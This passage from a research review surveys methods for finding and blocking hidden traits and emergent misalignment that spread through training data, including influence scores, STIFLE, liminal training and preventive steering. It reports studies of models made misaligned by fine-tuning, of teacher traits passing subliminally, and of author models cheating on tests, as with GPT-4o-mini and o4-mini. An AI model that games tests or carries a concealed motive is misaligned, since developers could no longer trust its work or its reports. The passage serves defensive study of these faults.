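*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the score approximates a much slower calculation that uses gradients to estimate how much each example strengthens a trait. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, compared with 1,170 for the full calculation. Skipping step 4 reduced the time to 57 seconds.

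They tested these methods on four datasets in which half the examples were bad. Removing the highest-scoring examples made the retrained models less evil. But the quick scores were unreliable when the bad examples were maths solutions with mistakes, and the version without step 4 sometimes failed to find them. The model apparently doesn't represent incorrect maths as evil, even if training on it makes the model more evil.

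The quick version did better on conversations written by people. Training on a full collection of these conversations raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the screen rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The differences in evil scores are small, but this is one of the few tests on human-written data.

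### What a text filter misses

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on datasets from biased sources. People and language models had screened out anything related to the favoured subject, and a keyword filter and a GPT-4o judge found nothing in what remained. The researchers averaged the model's activations over a dataset. Without training the model on that dataset, they added a multiple of the average to its activations while it answered test questions, and counted how often it named the subject. The table shows their results for Qwen3-14B.

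| Favoured subject | Named before training | Named after training | Predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The method predicted the right direction for three subjects and the wrong direction for New York, and it greatly underestimated the effect for Reagan. The researchers also tried a range of multiples and reported the best result. If "best" means closest to the actual outcome, a developer who doesn't yet know the outcome couldn't choose the multiple that way. Each biased dataset also came entirely from a biased source, and a mixture would be harder to judge. Still, a prediction took about 450 seconds of computing, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for training and testing the model.

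### Finding harmful examples and preventing harm

Even a screen that identifies bad examples may not pick out the ones that contribute most to misalignment. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, 2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. They then used gradients to estimate each example's influence on those answers. Removing the most influential fifth and retraining lowered the rate to 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing the fifth that a harm classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference.

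When half the advice was good, the classifier separated good from bad almost perfectly (AUC 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for the influence scores), yet filtering by influence worked at least as well as filtering by the classifier. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a dataset cleaned for one model may not suit another. Even the best filter gained only five points on the all-bad dataset, which isn't surprising, since a random 5% of the examples was enough to produce the full effect.

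Removing the training examples behind a behaviour has had mixed results on realistic data. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* found that OLMo 2 7B had begun to comply with certain harmful requests during training, and traced this fault to particular examples. Removing those examples and retraining reduced it significantly. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tested activation-based methods, simple classifiers on activations and a language model judge on broader behaviours. These often did worse than removing examples at random, except on refusal. The two results may be compatible, since Goodfire's fault also concerned refusal. Refusal may depend on a few identifiable examples, while broader dispositions are spread over the whole dataset, as the earlier argument about weak traces suggests.

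### Discovering a trait nobody has named

A projection score works only for a trait the developer already suspects. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, present a method called STIFLE that doesn't need one. It examines the changes that training makes to a model's weights, not the text. One teacher writes datasets for several different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the same base model on each. If the teacher has a hidden trait, every copy should move towards it by about the same amount, whereas the skills they learn will vary with the task. The estimate of the trait's direction is

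û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄,

where Δ̄ is the average weight change and S measures how much the changes vary between datasets.

Suppose training on three datasets moves the copies 1.05, 0.9 and 1.05 units towards the trait and 2, 6 and 10 units towards some skill. The average change is 1 unit towards the trait and 6 towards the skill, so it mostly reflects the skill. Multiplying by S⁻¹ divides each average by the variance of the three changes, which is 0.005 for the trait and about 10.7 for the skill. This gives 200 for the trait and about 0.56 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait.

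Egan and colleagues tested this on ten tasks, including lists of names, lists of minerals and news summaries, all written by a teacher prompted to love one animal. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and subtracted it from the weight change for the tenth. On the tasks where they measured performance, subtracting some amount of it removed the preference without harming performance. When they subtracted several times too much, the model began to name the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" A developer could therefore discover the trait without knowing what to ask about, although the model performs its tasks badly after that much subtraction.

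The evidence covers only animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with small adapters and the same teacher prompt for every task. STIFLE returns a direction whether or not there is a trait, so someone has to interpret it. It needs several varied datasets from one teacher, which rules out most data collected from the web. It would probably miss the motive in the `min_of_three` example, because an instruction to pass tests affects coding data and little else.

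### Penalising early drift

Changing the training method leaves the data alone and limits what the student takes from it. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* introduces liminal training, which penalises a student for moving away from the base model early on. The loss is

L = L_task + λ(t) · T² Σₖ KL(p₀,ₖ ‖ pₖ).

L_task is the usual fine-tuning loss. At each position k in the response, p₀,ₖ and pₖ are the next-token probabilities of the base model and the student, and the KL divergence measures how far apart they are. The temperature T = 2 flattens both sets of probabilities, so unlikely tokens count for more. The weight λ is 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to 0.

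The researchers tested this on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over models and animals, ordinary fine-tuning on a biased teacher's number sequences raised the probability of naming the teacher's animal by 3.0 points, while liminal training raised it by 0.2. For maths solutions, liminal training cut the 3.3-point rise reported earlier to 0.9 points. Maths accuracy still improved nearly as much, by 22.2 points instead of 23.0, but Llama 3 8B's gain was 7.3 points smaller. The animal probabilities are averages over the whole training run, which may overstate the benefit of a method that acts early.

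A second experiment shows the trade-off more clearly. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths solutions that GPT-4.1 nano wrote in French, then asked Qwen questions in English.

| Training method | Answers in French | Maths accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Liminal training | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Penalty in the first pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
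| Penalty in the last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |
| Constant penalty | 4.3% | 38.2% |

The penalty works much better when it comes early. If it is late, the student picks up the style first, and the penalty then interferes with the maths. The researchers don't know why the early penalty works so well.

Liminal training also outperformed paraphrasing, but the comparison covered only the version described earlier, which rewords the prompts, so the result is little evidence about rewriting the responses. There is also no evidence that liminal training prevents misalignment from spreading, because the researchers couldn't reliably transmit misalignment in these models. The method requires a second pass through the model for every batch and extra memory to hold both sets of probabilities.

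### Safeguards against emergent misalignment

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared four safeguards against misalignment, along with inoculation prompts, in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML.

- A KL penalty works as in liminal training, but with constant weight.
- An activation penalty punishes changes in the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities.
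- Preventive steering adds an evil persona vector to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. Since the vector already supplies the push towards evil, the weights don't have to learn it.
- Interleaving mixes helpful examples into the data, here 5% extra. In the improved version, the researchers pick examples that deliberately misaligned models find much more surprising than an aligned model does, and leave out refusals.

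The first column of figures in the table averages the results for Qwen2.5-7B over bad code and bad legal, medical and security advice. The second shows whether a model could still learn arithmetic in which the operators have swapped meanings. The third shows a smaller model's accuracy on maths problems after reinforcement learning. That model scored 66.3% before training.

| Safeguard | Misaligned answers | Swapped arithmetic | Maths after reinforcement learning |
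| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.8% | 37.7% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 0.0% | 87.7% |
| Activation penalty | 18.8% | 37.7% | not reported |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 39.2% | 38.3% |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2% | 38.2% | 91.3% |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0% | 38.5% | not reported |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 38.4% | 91.0% |

The KL penalty stopped the model from learning anything that contradicted its habits, but it did no harm on questions in Faroese, a more realistic unfamiliar task. Preventive steering ruined reinforcement learning, probably because the model has to produce its own answers while being steered towards evil. Most of these results come from single runs.

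Kaczér and colleagues prefer interleaving with selected examples. With this safeguard, a model trained on bad medical advice still gave bad answers to 52% of medical questions, as many as with no safeguard. They treat this limit partly as an advantage, since they want customers to be able to train models on unusual tasks. Interleaving is also a form of dilution, which in other experiments hid misalignment until a prompt resembled the training data. A developer who fears a hidden motive would want to test for such misalignment before relying on interleaving.

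### When pushing against the persona backfires

In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tried a related safeguard on Qwen2.5-32B. They removed the persona direction from the activations throughout training on insecure code, so that the model couldn't use it to fit the data, and put it back for testing. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%. Removing a random direction left the rate at 4.4%, so the choice of direction mattered.

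An inoculation prompt that presented the code as a legitimate security exercise reduced misalignment to 0.0%. The test questions contained no reminder of the exercise, so this result doesn't rule out conditional misalignment. The share of the model's coherent code that was insecure also fell, from 28% to 10%. Each result comes from one training run.

When Drake and Eberstadt trained a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the persona, misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%. This happened in all three training runs, while steering in random directions didn't raise the rate. They think training compensated by pushing the weights harder towards the persona, which showed once the steering stopped. Preventive steering uses the same compensation in reverse, by steering the model towards the persona during training so that the weights move towards it less.

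They suggest that the model uses the persona as a shortcut for learning to write insecure code, so blocking the persona makes the model learn some other way. Bad medical advice is already close to general misbehaviour, and the persona is part of how the model learns to give it. If that is right, a developer needs to know what kind of harm the data contains before choosing a safeguard, but doesn't know this when the motive is hidden.

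### Recording and replacing the author

A developer who records which model and prompt produced each synthetic example can test the author directly by running that model with the same prompt on new tasks. In the experiment on honest code, GPT-4o-mini cheated 28% of the time under the original prompt, so a test of 20 new tasks would have a 99.9% chance of revealing at least one cheat.

Rare faults take more testing to find. Among o4-mini's passing puzzle solutions, 1.2% were cheats. If an author cheated at that rate, a developer who tested it on 20 tasks would have only about a one-in-five chance of seeing a cheat, and would need about 250 tasks for a 95% chance. The developer must also know what to look for. A developer testing a model that writes number sequences would not ask it about owls without some reason to.

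If the author fails the test, the developer could try removing the trait's direction from its activations as it writes, which worked for Blank and colleagues. But *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that one direction may not always capture the trait. When the researchers trained only a steering vector on a prompted teacher's data, the preference didn't reliably transfer. They also found that the data reflects whether the teacher got its trait from a prompt or from steering, and even which layer was steered.

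The other option is to keep the questions but have a different model answer them. Subliminal traces are mostly specific to one model, so answers from an unrelated model should contain few that the student can absorb. Blank and colleagues found that a trait's direction in OLMo didn't help OLMo predict number sequences that Qwen had written with the same trait. Directions did help across two versions of OLMo 3, so a model from the same family doesn't count as unrelated.

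A new author still brings its own visible habits and views. The French solutions came from a model unrelated to the student, and the student picked up the French anyway. New answers also leave the original choice of questions in place. Using the student's own base model as the author, with no special prompt, would avoid introducing a foreign author, and the subliminal learning theorem would then give no direction for the student to drift in. But the student could learn little from such answers except through the developer's selection among them. Even neutral data can shift a model's preferences. In the liminal training experiments, animal preferences wandered during training on a neutral teacher's answers, and more so for animals the model already liked (correlation 0.83 for maths solutions).

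No study here compares regenerated answers with sanitized ones on the same questions, so the case for regeneration rests on indirect evidence.

| Method | What it acts on | Evidence | Known failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Projection score | Single examples before training, with content, style and structure combined | Kowal and colleagues made models less evil by removing high scorers | Unreliable on flawed maths, and needs a named trait |
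| Average activations of a dataset | The whole dataset before training, including selection | Wang, Xu and colleagues predicted three of four shifts in the right direction | Got New York backwards |
| Influence scores | Single examples, after a trial training run | Paulo and colleagues cut misalignment from 45% to 40% | Small gain, and scores differ between models |
| STIFLE | Weight changes from several trial runs | Egan and colleagues found and removed animal preferences | Needs varied datasets from one teacher |
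| Liminal training | Mainly the early part of training | *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* reports much weaker transfer in five models | Some loss of task learning, and no evidence on misalignment |
| Constant KL penalty | All of training | Kaczér and colleagues cut misalignment from 18.8% to 1.6% | Blocked learning of swapped arithmetic |
| Preventive steering | Activations during training | Kaczér and colleagues cut misalignment to 0.8% | Ruined reinforcement learning |
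| Interleaving selected examples | The mix of training data | Kaczér and colleagues cut misalignment to 1.0% | Bad answers remain within the training domain |
| Removing the persona direction | Activations during training | Drake and Eberstadt cut misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6% | Steering away from the persona doubled misalignment with medical advice |
| Testing the recorded author | The model and prompt behind the data | GPT-4o-mini cheated openly under the prompt behind a dataset with no cheats | Misses rare or unsuspected traits, and rarely possible for human authors |
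| Regenerating the answers | Content, style and structure of responses, but not the choice of questions | Subliminal transfer between model families is weak | Brings in the new author's visible habits and views |
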